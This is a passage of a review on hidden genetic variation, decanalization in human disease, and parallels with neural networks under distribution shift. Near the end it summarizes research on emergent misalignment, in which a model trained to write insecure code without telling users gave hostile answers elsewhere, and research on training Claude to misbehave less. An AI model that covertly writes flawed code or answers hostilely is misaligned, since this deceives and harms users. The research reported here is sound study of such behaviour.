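Different kinds of novelty are hard to test with natural populations, because most of their new environments differ from the old ones only in the amount of something familiar. Salt, warmth, altitude and day length all vary within the range of most species, and tadpoles of Couch's spadefoot share their ponds with shrimp. In Riley's terms, these are extreme novel environments. The field studies therefore provide little evidence about absolute novelty, such as a new pollutant.

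A population's history should matter more, since variation stays hidden only if selection seldom acts on it. Day lengths change through the season, so damselflies everywhere experience some of the cues they would meet elsewhere. There may also have been too little time for hidden variation to build up. The northern population probably separated from the southern ones about 5,000 years ago, and the species has one generation a year. If selection had previously removed the relevant variants from a population with an effective size (Ne) of 100,000, mutation would have restored only about 2.5 percent of the neutral variation that would eventually accumulate.

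Some evidence supports a role for a population's history. The freshwater snail *Physa acuta* fertilizes its own eggs when predators are near and otherwise mates. In a population that usually mated, reproductive traits had more genetic variance when the snails sensed predators. American toad eggs hatch early if a water mould infects them. At a site where infection was common, hatching time had less genetic variance in infected eggs. Ledón-Rettig and colleagues discuss both cases in their 2014 review and point out that most such studies cover a single population, so the studies cannot show that history caused the difference.

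The same review proposes a better test. In ponds with *Spea* tadpoles, which would eat them, *Scaphiopus* tadpoles keep to the edges and miss the shrimp in the middle. Couch's spadefoot lives with *Spea* in some places and without it in others. If it matters how rarely a population has eaten shrimp, a shrimp diet should expose more variation in populations that have long lived with *Spea* than in those that have not. The eastern spadefoot never lives with *Spea*, which might be why shrimp alone did not increase the heritability of gut length or jaw-muscle area in that species, but the two species probably differ in many other ways.

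Results can also depend on which trait researchers measure, as with the daisies and tadpoles, and on the age at which they measure it. *The mean and variance of climate change in the oceans* reports that genetic variance in the body size of young marine sticklebacks was highest at 21°C when the fish were 30 days old, but later was highest in fish raised at randomly varying temperatures.

The significant increases reported from small experiments are also probably too large on average, because an experiment with low power usually detects a real twofold increase only if chance has inflated the estimate.

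### From exposure to adaptation in the wild

To show that hidden variation helped a wild population adapt, researchers would have to find that a new environment exposed it, that selection then favoured some of the exposed variants, and that those variants became common. No study described here does all of this for the same variants. The experiments on tadpoles, dung flies and damselflies did not follow selection over later generations. The *Senecio* team recorded which seedlings survived but not how many offspring they left, and it is unknown whether either species could persist at the other's elevation long enough to adapt. Nobody has matched the variants exposed in surface fish to those carried by cavefish.

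Robinson (2013), in *Evolution of growth by genetic accommodation in Icelandic freshwater stickleback*, compared marine sticklebacks, fish from recently founded freshwater populations and fish from well-adapted lake populations, treating them as three stages of adaptation to fresh water. Marine families differed more in growth at low salinity than at high salinity, which indicates that low salinity exposed cryptic genetic variation. In the recently founded populations, fish whose growth responded more strongly to low salinity also grew faster when raised there. The lake populations had evolved both faster growth and a stronger response. Their growth still depended on salinity, so genetic assimilation had not occurred.

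One would expect this sequence if selection had used the exposed variation. But the lake fish do not descend from the marine fish in the experiment, and their lakes differ from the sea in much more than salinity. Robinson also did not identify the alleles, so the faster growth could depend partly on variants that low salinity does not expose in marine fish.

Barrett and colleagues (2008) measured selection on known alleles in a new environment, which Robinson's comparison did not do, though the variation they studied was not cryptic. They moved marine sticklebacks into freshwater ponds and tracked two alleles of *Ectodysplasin*, a gene that affects the number of bony plates on the fish's sides. The allele for fewer plates, which has repeatedly taken over in freshwater populations, became more common within a single generation once the plates had developed. Selection opposed the same allele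 in younger fish, so the gene or nearby genes probably affect other traits too. Geneticists could run the same kind of experiment on cryptic variation if they found alleles that alter growth only at low salinity.

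## Human data: modern environments, metabolic disease and psychiatric disorders

Industrialization has changed what most people eat, how much they move and which infections they meet, in some places within a single lifetime. Obesity, type 2 diabetes and heart disease have become common over the same period, and hidden genetic variation might be part of the reason. Researchers can't test this by moving people into a new environment, as Barrett and colleagues did with sticklebacks, but they can look for evidence in large health surveys that include genetic data.

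### Gibson's hypothesis

In 2009 the geneticist Greg Gibson proposed that modern life has decanalized human physiology. He argued that over millions of generations, stabilizing selection kept traits such as blood sugar and immune responses near an optimum and favoured combinations of genes that held them there, so hidden alleles could accumulate. People then changed their diets and hygiene, moved into cities and lit their evenings artificially. In his view, these changes disrupted the old gene combinations, the hidden alleles began to have effects, and these traits varied more from person to person, so more people had values extreme enough to make them ill.

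*Lessons from Model Organisms* (2012) supports Gibson's account by pointing out that, for a surprising number of disease-linked variants, the risky allele is ancestral and the protective allele arose later, so recent harmful mutations cannot easily explain the disease. But an allele that past selection favoured, or one that always had a slight effect, could just as well be ancestral. Paaby and Rockman's (2014) review of hidden variation across species described its role in emerging human diseases as potential.

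A rise in disease is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve and people more than three standard deviations above the average are ill. The table compares two changes that make the illness equally common.

| | Below −3 | Above 3 (ill) | Above 4 (severely ill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original population | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| Standard deviation 30% larger | 1.05% | 1.05% | 0.10% |
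| Average higher by 0.69 standard deviations | 0.01% | 1.05% | 0.05% |

Both changes multiply the number of ill people by nearly eight, but only the first is decanalization. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure the trait itself across the whole population, including people with unusually low values.

*Phenotypic decanalization driven by social determinants could explain variance patterns for glycemia* proposes that stressful social conditions could make blood sugar vary more among adults in Argentine cities. But more varied diets and jobs could account for all of any such increase, whereas Gibson's hypothesis requires genetic variance to have risen.

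### Polygenic scores in the UK Biobank

Gibson and colleagues later tested the idea in *Canalization of the Polygenic Risk for Common Diseases and Traits* (Nagpal, Tandon and Gibson, 2022), using data from the UK Biobank, a study that recruited about 500,000 volunteers aged 40 to 69. For each of 408,925 participants who described themselves as White British, they calculated polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many variants on a trait.

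The researchers studied ten phenotypes. Seven were yes-or-no traits: coronary artery disease, type 2 diabetes, depression, inflammatory bowel disease, having a college degree, obesity defined by body mass index (BMI), and obesity defined by waist-to-hip ratio. The three continuous traits were BMI, waist-to-hip ratio and years of education. They also split the participants into two groups by each of 151 exposures, such as diet, exercise, income and the health of relatives.

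For each split, Nagpal and colleagues ranked people by polygenic score, divided them into 100 equal bins and plotted the share with the trait in each bin, which gave one prevalence-risk curve per group. For obesity and handedness, the two curves coincided. In both groups, fewer than 5 percent of people with the lowest scores were obese, compared with about 20 percent of those with middling scores and more than 60 percent of those with the highest. People who ate a lot of beef were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to be obese whatever their score. Walking pace made little difference at the lowest scores, but slower walkers with middling scores were 20 percentage points more likely to be obese than brisk walkers, and the gap reached 30 points at higher scores.

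In about a fifth of all comparisons, the gap between the curves changed steadily with the score. This pattern could reflect decanalization, in which an unhealthy environment increases the effects of risk alleles, but the gap can also widen when no allele's effect changes. Suppose that disease occurs when a person's liability exceeds a threshold, that an exposure raises everyone's liability by 0.3, and that a low score lowers it by 1 while a high score raises it by 1.

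| Polygenic score | Ill, unexposed | Ill, exposed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.41% | 0.95% | 0.5 points |
| Middle | 5.0% | 8.9% | 3.9 points |
| High | 25.9% | 36.5% | 10.6 points |

The gap grows twentyfold because more people with high scores are already close to the threshold. Nagpal and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a similar model to the two curves and calculating how much the gap should widen if score and exposure did not interact. They compared this with how much the gap actually widened from people more than two standard deviations below the average score to people more than two above it. They called the result decanalization if the gap widened much more than expected, and canalization if it widened much less.

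| Trait and exposure | Observed widening (points) | Expected without interaction | Departure (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, sex | 27.6 | 14.9 | +3.9 |
| Obesity by BMI, walking pace | 29.0 | 23.8 | +3.0 |
| Type 2 diabetes, walking pace | 17.7 | 13.1 | +2.0 |
| Obesity by BMI, body size at age 10 | 11.5 | 15.5 | −2.3 |
| Depression, household income | −3.4 | 0.3 | −2.5 |
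| Obesity by BMI, heavy physical work | −3.0 | 3.3 | −3.6 |

The correction matters a great deal. For obesity and walking pace, the model without any interaction predicts about four-fifths of the widening.

Across the five diseases, with obesity measured both ways, 38 exposures departed from expectation by more than two standard deviations; 28 pointed to decanalization and 10 to canalization. Nagpal and colleagues expected two or three per trait by chance, or 12 to 18 in total. If the departures were normally distributed, chance would produce about 27 in 600 comparisons, counting both directions. The excess is modest, and some of the exposures overlap, such as walking pace and the duration of walks.

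The evidence is stronger for BMI on its continuous scale, where prevalence does not complicate the comparison. The gap in BMI widened with the score for 82 of 126 exposures. For 32 of those, it widened significantly even after the team transformed the values to fit a bell curve, which reduces the scale effects that can make variance rise with the average. For instance, people in deprived areas had higher BMIs than people elsewhere, especially if their scores were high. The gap in obesity between these groups still widened with the score when the team moved the cutoff so that obesity was equally common in both.

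Waist-to-hip ratio gave the opposite result, with 20 exposures suggesting canalization and 8 suggesting decanalization. Nagpal and colleagues suggest that selection acted differently on the two traits. But when they used waist-to-hip ratio to classify people as obese or not, 7 exposures suggested decanalization and only 3 suggested canalization. Because the result reverses depending on how the trait is measured, it is weak evidence for a claim about the trait's evolution.

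### What the curves can reveal about evolution

The labels also depend on which group counts as normal. About 35 percent of participants had a degree in both more and less deprived areas, but in the more deprived areas, people with low scores for education were 3 percentage points less likely to have one and people with high scores were 3 points more likely. Nagpal and colleagues discuss this as decanalization by poverty, but their procedure classes it as canalization because it treats the group with the slightly higher share of graduates as the perturbed one. A test of Gibson's hypothesis needs a group living in an environment like the one in which humans evolved, and neither half of a British cohort born in the mid-twentieth century did.

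A polygenic score may also miss newly exposed variation. In the earlier ten-locus example, a score based on the five loci that matter under usual conditions would predict nothing in the new environment, even though VA had risen twentyfold. A steeper curve means the variants already in the score have larger effects, but a flatter one could mean either that development buffers them or that other variants now matter more.

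The curves also don't show what causes what. Illness can make people walk slowly or nap during the day, and those at the highest genetic risk may become the most ill and change their habits the most. Nagpal and colleagues excluded five exposures that were almost certainly consequences of disease, including shortness of breath, but kept walking pace and napping. The curve for type 2 diabetes was also steeper among people whose fathers had diabetes, probably because families share risky variants that the score leaves out. Causation is more plausible when the exposure comes before the disease. For example, the score had a weaker effect on diabetes and heart disease among people who were breastfed as babies.

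The team had no second cohort to check the results, and UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than the general population. Still, the curves can help predict disease, whatever produces them. A person at the 25th percentile of genetic risk for type 2 diabetes with a household income below £52,000 had about the same chance of the disease, 4 percent, as a person at the 75th percentile with a higher income.

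### Mismatch and thrifty genes

Modern conditions could make old alleles harmful even if those alleles were never hidden. Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, treat decanalization as one form of evolutionary mismatch, in which a condition becomes more common or severe because an organism is poorly adapted to a novel environment. They ask for three kinds of evidence before calling a disease a mismatch: the disease is more common in the novel environment, a particular feature of that environment accounts for the difference, and the mechanism is known. At the genetic level, that means a variant with a history of selection whose effect on health differs between the old environment and the new one.

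The best-known mismatch account, much older than Gibson's, is the geneticist James Neel's 1962 proposal that selection had favoured "thrifty" genotypes, which store fat efficiently when food is plentiful and so help their carriers survive famine. In his account, the same genotypes lead to diabetes where food is always plentiful. Brassington, Arner and colleagues (2024) compare this idea with several rivals in *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses*.

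| Account | Source of the risk | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Decanalization | Alleles that stable development had hidden | More genetic variance in modern conditions |
| Thrifty genotype | Alleles that selection favoured when food was scarce | Signs of past selection, and a benefit where food is scarce |
| Drifty genotype | Alleles that spread by drift | No signs of past selection in their favour |
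| Thrifty phenotype | Poor nutrition early in life | Disease more common after low birth weight |

Neel's version rests on a weak premise, because ethnographic records do not show that hunter-gatherers regularly went hungry. They limit hunger by moving, eating many kinds of food and sharing it. Sharing would also have made survival more even during a shortage, which would have weakened selection. Some researchers therefore argue that a generally tight energy budget, rather than famine, made the whole human species thrifty. That could explain why people everywhere gain weight on an industrial diet, but alleles that everyone carries cannot explain why some people gain more than others.

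The thrifty phenotype hypothesis has broader support, since low birth weight is associated with later metabolic disease in about 30 populations. Early nutrition and alleles could both matter, so the hypothesis doesn't compete directly with the genetic accounts. Brassington and colleagues consider the drifty genotype hypothesis largely untested.

Few individual alleles meet the genetic standard that Lea and colleagues set. Variants of the gene *APOL1* protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, and are common in African populations. In African Americans, who are not exposed to the parasites, they raise the risk of kidney disease. A variant of *CREBRF* that is common in Samoa shows signs of past selection and makes cells store more fat. It raises the risk of obesity 1.3-fold but lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes 1.6-fold, whereas Neel's account of diabetes predicts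 that such a variant would raise diabetes risk. The evidence across many genes is also mixed. One analysis found signs of selection on variants linked to coronary artery disease more often than expected by chance, while another found no such pattern at 30 loci for type 2 diabetes and obesity.

These cases support mismatch in general more than they support decanalization. The *APOL1* variants became common because selection favoured a benefit they had at the time, not because they drifted while their effects were hidden. Their harm to the kidneys could still have been hidden, like the effect of *nath-10* on the nematode's vulva.

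According to Lea and colleagues, scans of the UK Biobank have found only a handful of single variants whose effects on diseases such as obesity, diabetes and depression depend on lifestyle. Polygenic scores can detect interactions too small to find one at a time, but only if most of the variants in the score have stronger effects in the same environment. This may be why Nagpal and colleagues found interactions much more often than the scans did.

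### The Turkana and the Orang Asli

In populations whose way of life is changing quickly, people of similar ancestry live in both older and newer conditions, so studying them avoids one weakness of the British data. The Turkana of northwest Kenya were traditionally nomadic herders who lived mainly on milk, meat and blood, and many have since moved to towns. The Orang Asli, the Indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia, traditionally hunted, gathered and farmed in the rainforest. Some members of both groups still eat little processed food and are very active, though neither group represents ancestral humans exactly.

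Brassington and colleagues report data on more than 600 Orang Asli from ten villages. Across the villages, the share of people who had recently eaten wild meat ranged from 3 to 94 percent. Average waist size ranged from 68 to 93 centimetres among women and from 66 to 83 centimetres among men, and was larger in villages closer to Kuala Lumpur. Much of the change in lifestyle had happened within one or two generations, too quickly for selection to have altered allele frequencies much.

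Watowich, Arner and colleagues (2026), in *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health*, examined which parts of this change matter most. They scored about 3,700 Turkana and 1,119 Orang Asli on ten lifestyle scales and related the scores to 16 health measures, including body fat, cholesterol and blood pressure. In both groups, scales based on infrastructure and household possessions predicted health better than scales based on diet. Women's body composition generally differed more with urban living than men's, although in the Orang Asli this sex difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

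Watowich and colleagues suggest that electricity and plumbing accompany less physical activity and indicate how long a community has had access to shops. Electricity and plumbing probably do not harm health directly. People also remember their diets imperfectly, which would make diet look less important than it is. The team measured each person only once, so the study cannot show how a person's health changes when their lifestyle does.

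Both sets of results concern the effects of lifestyle, and they would look the same with or without genetic interactions. Two equally common genotypes and their average waist sizes can serve as an example.

| | Forest village | Town, no interaction | Town, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 70 cm | 82 cm | 76 cm |
| Genotype B | 72 cm | 84 cm | 90 cm |
| Average | 71 cm | 83 cm | 83 cm |

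In both versions of the town, the average is 12 centimetres higher than in the village, but the difference between the genotypes grows only in the second version, from 2 to 14 centimetres. A researcher who compares averages without genotype data cannot tell which version is true.

Researchers have searched the genomes of the Turkana and of the Tsimane of Bolivia for signs of past selection. In 2024 Brassington and colleagues were sequencing Orang Asli genomes to find out whether alleles that helped people in traditional settings now raise their risk of disease. The *APOE4* allele may be one such allele. It raises the risk of heart disease and Alzheimer's disease in industrial countries, but among the Tsimane it is associated with less inflammation and no apparent increase in heart disease.

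That search is better suited to finding thrifty alleles than hidden ones, because it starts from alleles with a history of positive selection. A test of decanalization would instead estimate additive genetic variance (VA) from relatives in villages and in towns and compare the two. Comparing total variance would be an easier first check, because estimating VA takes far more people. In either comparison, families who stay in a village may differ from those who leave.

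### Schizophrenia and autism

In 2011, McGrath and colleagues extended Gibson's argument to schizophrenia, giving several reasons why the human brain might be easy to decanalize. More than half of all genes are active in it, and the cortex expanded so recently that selection may not have had time to stabilize its development. The brain also needs particular experiences during short periods of growth, after which it has few chances to recover from a disturbance.

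Their main evidence was that the risk of schizophrenia differs between groups. In a British study, the disorder was nine times as common among African Caribbeans as in the comparison population, and nearly six times as common among Black migrants from Africa, although rates in the countries of origin were not especially high. Studies in the Netherlands and Denmark found about twice the risk in people born and raised in cities. People born in winter or spring also have a slightly higher risk. McGrath and colleagues speculated that a lack of vitamin D before birth might contribute to all three patterns, because dark skin, city life and winter all reduce the amount the body makes from sunlight. They suggested that this lack makes brain development more variable, so more people cross the threshold for the disorder.

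The figures show that environment matters, but they are all rates of illness, and as in the threshold example, a rate can rise because the spread has widened or because the average has shifted. If the lifetime risk of a disorder rose ninefold from 0.5 to 4.5 percent, either a 52 percent larger standard deviation or a rise of 0.88 standard deviations in the average could explain it. McGrath and colleagues conceded that their framework might add little to existing ideas in neuroscience and did not narrow the search for genes or exposures.

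Burrows and Hannan (2013), in *Decanalization mediating gene-environment interactions in schizophrenia and other psychiatric disorders*, added autism, citing risk factors such as infection during pregnancy and air pollution around birth. They also described mice without a working gene for phospholipase C-β1, an enzyme that relays signals inside cells. In ordinary laboratory cages, these mice show behavior that resembles symptoms of schizophrenia. Some of the abnormalities were absent in mice raised in enriched cages, which offer more to explore and more room for exercise. Burrows and Hannan suggest that the ordinary cage may be the abnormal environment because it deprives mice of stimulation.

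This is good evidence of a gene-by-environment interaction, and it shows that results from mice tested in only one kind of cage may not hold in another. It is weaker evidence about hidden variation, because the experimenters created the mutation themselves. To test for decanalization, they could raise many natural strains in both kinds of cage and see whether the strains differ more in the poorer one.

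Direct evidence from people is harder to find. *25 years into research with the Méhes Scale* reports that people with schizophrenia have an excess of minor physical anomalies, slight irregularities in features such as the ears or hands. These anomalies suggest that something disturbed development early, perhaps before birth. But like asymmetry, they do not show whether genetic differences had larger effects than usual.

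The UK Biobank study comes closer with depression. Too little vigorous exercise seemed to strengthen the effect of the polygenic score, whereas tension seemed to weaken it slightly, even though tense people were more often depressed. Nagpal and colleagues warn that the score explains little of the variation in depression and that participants reported the condition themselves. None of the studies described here includes an equivalent test for schizophrenia or autism, which would compare the effects of genetic differences among, say, people born in cities with their effects among people born in the countryside, with the same correction for changed prevalence.

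### When thought becomes too fixed

Some psychiatrists and neuroscientists now use "canalization" for a different idea. In *Canalization and plasticity in psychopathology*, Carhart-Harris, Chandaria and colleagues (2023) propose that mental illnesses share a common factor, habits of thought and behaviour that have become too deeply fixed. A person might first adopt such a habit as a defence against distress. Each repetition strengthens the connections between the nerve cells involved, until the habit persists even when the evidence or the situation changes. On this view, treatment should loosen the habit, and they suggest that psychedelic drugs combined with psychological support might do so.

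| | Gibson's hypothesis | Carhart-Harris and colleagues' theory |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the channel | Natural selection over many generations | Learning during one person's life |
| What goes wrong | Too little canalization | Too much canalization |
| Expected sign | More variation among people | Less flexible thought and behaviour within a person |

Both claims could be true, although they sound contradictory. An unusual environment might make brain development more variable across a population, while some of the people affected settle into rigid habits of thought. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for or against the other. A study of genetic variance would not test the theory of fixed habits. To do that, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and measure how readily they revise their beliefs.

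The commentary *Reflections on Canalization and Psychopathology* calls the theory "a new descriptive metaphor" and criticizes its idiosyncratic terminology. Waddington's valleys were already a metaphor for embryonic development, and the evidence from flies and yeast does not carry over when the theory applies them to beliefs. Other researchers have since restated the theory in terms of deep learning, which gives the valleys a more exact meaning in artificial networks.

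## Comparison with neural networks under distribution shift

An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers show it examples, measure its error and repeatedly change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a procedure called gradient descent. A network that does well on its training examples may do badly when the inputs it later receives differ from those it was trained on, a change called distribution shift.

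The proposed parallel with biology starts from the fact that many sets of weights can fit the same training examples, much as all the genotypes in a genotype network produce one phenotype. Differences among these sets of weights do not affect training error, just as differences among those genotypes do not affect fitness under stabilizing selection. An unfamiliar input might therefore reveal differences between networks, as a novel environment reveals differences between organisms.

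### A network with two weights

Suppose a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example the two inputs are equal, and the correct output is their shared value. Any weights that sum to 1 therefore fit the training data perfectly. After training, the network receives the input (1, −1) and outputs w₁ − w₂.

| Weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
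| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 5 |

Which of these solutions gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights. Because the inputs are always equal in training, each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays fixed. The output on the unfamiliar input (1, −1) equals this difference, so it depends entirely on the starting values. Weights that start at (0, 0) stop at (0.5, 0.5) and give 0 on that input, while weights that start at (0.3, −0.1) stop at (0.7, 0.3) and give 0.4.

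Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training keeps the sum close to 1 but does nothing to maintain the gap, so the gap fades towards zero. Weight decay therefore acts on the gap even though the gap has no effect on training performance, somewhat like the weak selection on imperfectly hidden variants in Masel's argument. However, weight decay shrinks the gap whether or not the gap would do harm.

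In a population, by contrast, the gap between the weights would drift if mutations added small random amounts to either weight and selection removed individuals whose weights did not sum to about 1. With random steps of standard deviation 0.01 per generation, a lineage's gap would typically move by about 1 over 10,000 generations. Two populations separated for that long could easily give opposite outputs on (1, −1), while every network trained from (0, 0) would give 0. The number of possible solutions is therefore a poor guide to how much real systems will differ, which also depends on how the process moves among those solutions.

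Rare exposure also affects networks and organisms differently. Suppose one training example in 10,000 is (1, −1), with a correct output of 1. At a typical learning rate of 0.01, each such example closes 2 percent of the remaining distance between the gap and 1. A million examples include about 100 of them, which together close 87 percent of the distance. No random drift opposes this change, so the threshold between selection and drift has no counterpart here. The contrast is less clear in a large network, because later training can overwrite what the network learned from a rare example.

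### What similar equations do not prove

The parallel also has a mathematical version. In quantitative genetics, Lande's equation predicts how selection changes the averages of several traits in one generation:

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the changes in the trait averages, β lists the strength of selection on each trait, and G is the G-matrix of genetic variances and covariances. If beak length and leg length each have a genetic variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, selection of strength 0.2 on beak length alone lengthens beaks by 0.2 and legs by 0.1 on average.

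A small step of gradient descent changes a network's outputs in a similar way:

Δf = −ηKg

Here Δf lists the changes in the network's outputs on different inputs, g is the gradient of the error with respect to those outputs, and η is the learning rate. The matrix K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a weight change that alters one output also alters another. In the two-weight network, the entry of K for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Training on the first input therefore does not change the output on the second, just as selection on one trait does not change an uncorrelated trait.

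This similarity is weak evidence of a deeper connection, because any system that responds in proportion to a small push obeys an equation of this form, including masses hanging from springs. The matrices also have different sources. G measures heritable differences among individuals, so it is zero in a population of identical clones, and selection cannot change them. K describes a single network, which can learn without variation among networks. Both equations also apply only over short periods or under restricted conditions. G can change with the environment, and K stays nearly constant during learning only in what theorists call the kernel regime.

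Some writers on AI extend this last point, arguing that evolution also reshapes the supply of variation, so that common mutations come to match the ways the environment often changes. Suppose the environment switches between two demands every 1,000 generations, and poorly adapted individuals lose 5 percent of their fitness. A lineage that readapts 10 generations sooner than its rivals has an average advantage of 0.05 × 10/1,000, or 0.0005 per generation. In a population with an Ne of 100,000, that is more than enough to overcome drift. But sex weakens this advantage, as it does for mutator alleles. A gene that improves variation may more often spread because it is immediately useful, with better variation as a side effect.

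In *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, Skriloff (2026) tested which parts of the biological account carry over to gradient descent by training a network alternately on two sets of true-or-false labels, over 9,720 runs. The results depended mainly on how many labels differed between the sets, the learning rate and the time between switches. The size of the set of equivalent solutions, which the biological models emphasize, had a negligible effect. This counts against the parallel, which starts from that set, although the networks were deliberately simple. They also kept learning after each switch, so the experiment does not show how a network with fixed weights would respond to unfamiliar inputs.

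### Separately trained models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new examples similar to the training data. They trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test was about 75.9 percent and varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point between classifiers, but it varied far more on corrupted versions of the images.

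The effect persists in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech transcription model using 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings. They trained it six times from identical weights, each time with a different random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. The runs' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on familiar recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers.

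Common Voice is also harder, and error rates can vary more on a harder test. Ginjala and colleagues therefore divided the standard deviation across seeds by the average error rate.

| Test recordings | Standard deviation across seeds, relative to average error |
|---|---|
| Familiar source, easy | 1.1% |
| Familiar source, hard | 4.7% |
| Common Voice | 18.6% |

Some of the increase in errors comes from the Common Voice recordings being harder, but most of it seems to come from the shift to a different kind of recording. The run with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on Common Voice, so a developer who selected a model by the usual test would have ended up with the one that did worst on Common Voice.

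The two-weight example cannot explain these differences, because all the runs had the same starting weights. The seed could affect the runs only through the order of the examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout turned off, 78 percent of the variation in the main measure of fairness between ethnic groups remained. The order of the examples is probably the main cause, although Ginjala and colleagues did not control small random differences in how the hardware adds numbers.

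More training data did not reliably make the runs agree. Going from 100 to 460 hours of similarly clean speech multiplied the variation across seeds by 1.37. Expanding the set to 960 hours, which added harder recordings, generally reduced it. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity, but the experiment meant to separate them was inconclusive. Variety also reduced hidden variation in Iwasaki and colleagues' simulated gene networks.

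Separately trained networks sometimes learn different rules. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports an experiment on English grammar with 80 random seeds. A network that turns statements into questions could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "The dog will sleep" into "Will the dog sleep?" For "The dog that can bark will sleep", moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Will the dog that can bark sleep?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?"

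The researchers tested the networks on sentences that distinguish a rule based on sentence structure from one based on word order. A network scores 100 percent if it consistently follows the structural rule and 0 percent if it follows the word-order rule. With some mixtures of training data, most scores were near one of these extremes. With one mixture, six-layer networks mostly scored 100 percent but sometimes 0, so their average score would describe almost none of them. Three-layer networks trained on the same mixture scored around 70 percent.

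Language models trained on ordinary text often agree more closely. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes. Training followed a highly consistent course in all but a few outlying runs. The largest models had 410 million weights, far fewer than leading commercial systems have.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained with different seeds disagree about the next word or part of a word. The models quickly became more alike, then diverged, and then all but the smaller ones slowly converged again, with larger models doing so faster. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. This resembles the rule that hidden variation builds up where exposure is rare, but a rare word in ordinary text is a much milder test than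 a distribution shift. Neither study of language models shows that large models would agree on inputs far from their training data.

### Whether the changes are erratic or systematic

Hidden variants that selection has never acted on should, in theory, push a trait in many directions. Neural networks sometimes change more coherently. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training examples included an innocent reason for the flawed code, such as a computer security class.

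The narrow training had apparently changed something more general than the model's coding, and the change had a recognizable direction. The effect was irregular, though, and the model answered most of the unrelated questions normally. Emergent misalignment also differs from the release of hidden variation because the researchers changed the model's weights by further training, whereas a heat shock exposes variants without changing a fly's genes. A closer biological counterpart is a correlated response to selection, in which breeding for one trait also changes another, like the longer legs in the example of Lande's equation.

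Further training can also have good effects in situations unlike the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training it on stories of AIs behaving well, and on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits.

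The last result is another example of underspecification, since two kinds of training can both improve a test score yet lead to different behaviour elsewhere. It also shows that developers can influence which solution a network reaches. On current evidence, chance can determine the solution, as in the grammar experiment, but a network may then apply it quite consistently, so failures under distribution shift need not be erratic.

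### Identical copies, fixed weights and repeated tests

Thousands of people can use copies of one trained model at once. Because the copies all have the same weights, they resemble a clone more than a natural population. If one copy handles an unfamiliar input badly, the others will too, apart from any randomness in their wording. By contrast, when a new diet exposes hidden variation in tadpoles, some families may do well and leave more offspring. The copies have no equivalent of additive genetic variance (VA), so there is no stored variation for selection to use.

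Researchers who want to measure the counterpart of decanalization in a neural network must therefore train the network several times, just as geneticists compare several inbred lines. Ginjala and colleagues estimate that detecting a moderate difference in one measure of fairness would require training each version of their speech model with five random seeds. Few developers could afford to train a leading language model from scratch five times for this purpose.

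A second difference is that stress can use up a cell's spare Hsp90, but an unfamiliar input uses up nothing in a network whose weights are fixed. In the two-weight example, the gap between the weights has no effect in training because the two inputs are always equal, not because a buffer hides it. The gap affects the output as soon as the inputs differ. Distribution shift therefore looks more like the release of hidden variation without a buffer that Hermisson and Wagner described than like the failure of a capacitor.

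Some networks have a kind of buffer against internal damage. In one language model, researchers found components that copy a person's name to the place where the sentence needs it. When they disabled these components, others that did not normally copy the name began to do so. This resembles the paired tomato genes, but it protects against damage to the network, not against unusual inputs.

Drift also poorly describes how training arrives at one solution among many. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the Great Leap in Evolvability*, reviews theories of why very large networks do well on new examples even though they have enough weights to memorize the training examples. One explanation is that gradient descent tends to reach simple, smooth solutions, partly because these occupy a larger share of the possible weights. Frank argues that natural selection should work similarly. He predicts that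 organisms with more complex gene regulation will cope better with novelty, so yeast should generalize better than bacteria, and animals better than single-celled organisms.

The argument is stronger for some parts of the theory than for others. A drifting population would also spend more time among common solutions, such as the common RNA folds. But mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes every weight in a direction that reduces the error, so a preference that comes from following the gradient need not carry over to evolution. Frank offers no new data. A direct test could compare how well yeast and bacteria perform in conditions new to both, although it would be hard to make the conditions equally novel for each.

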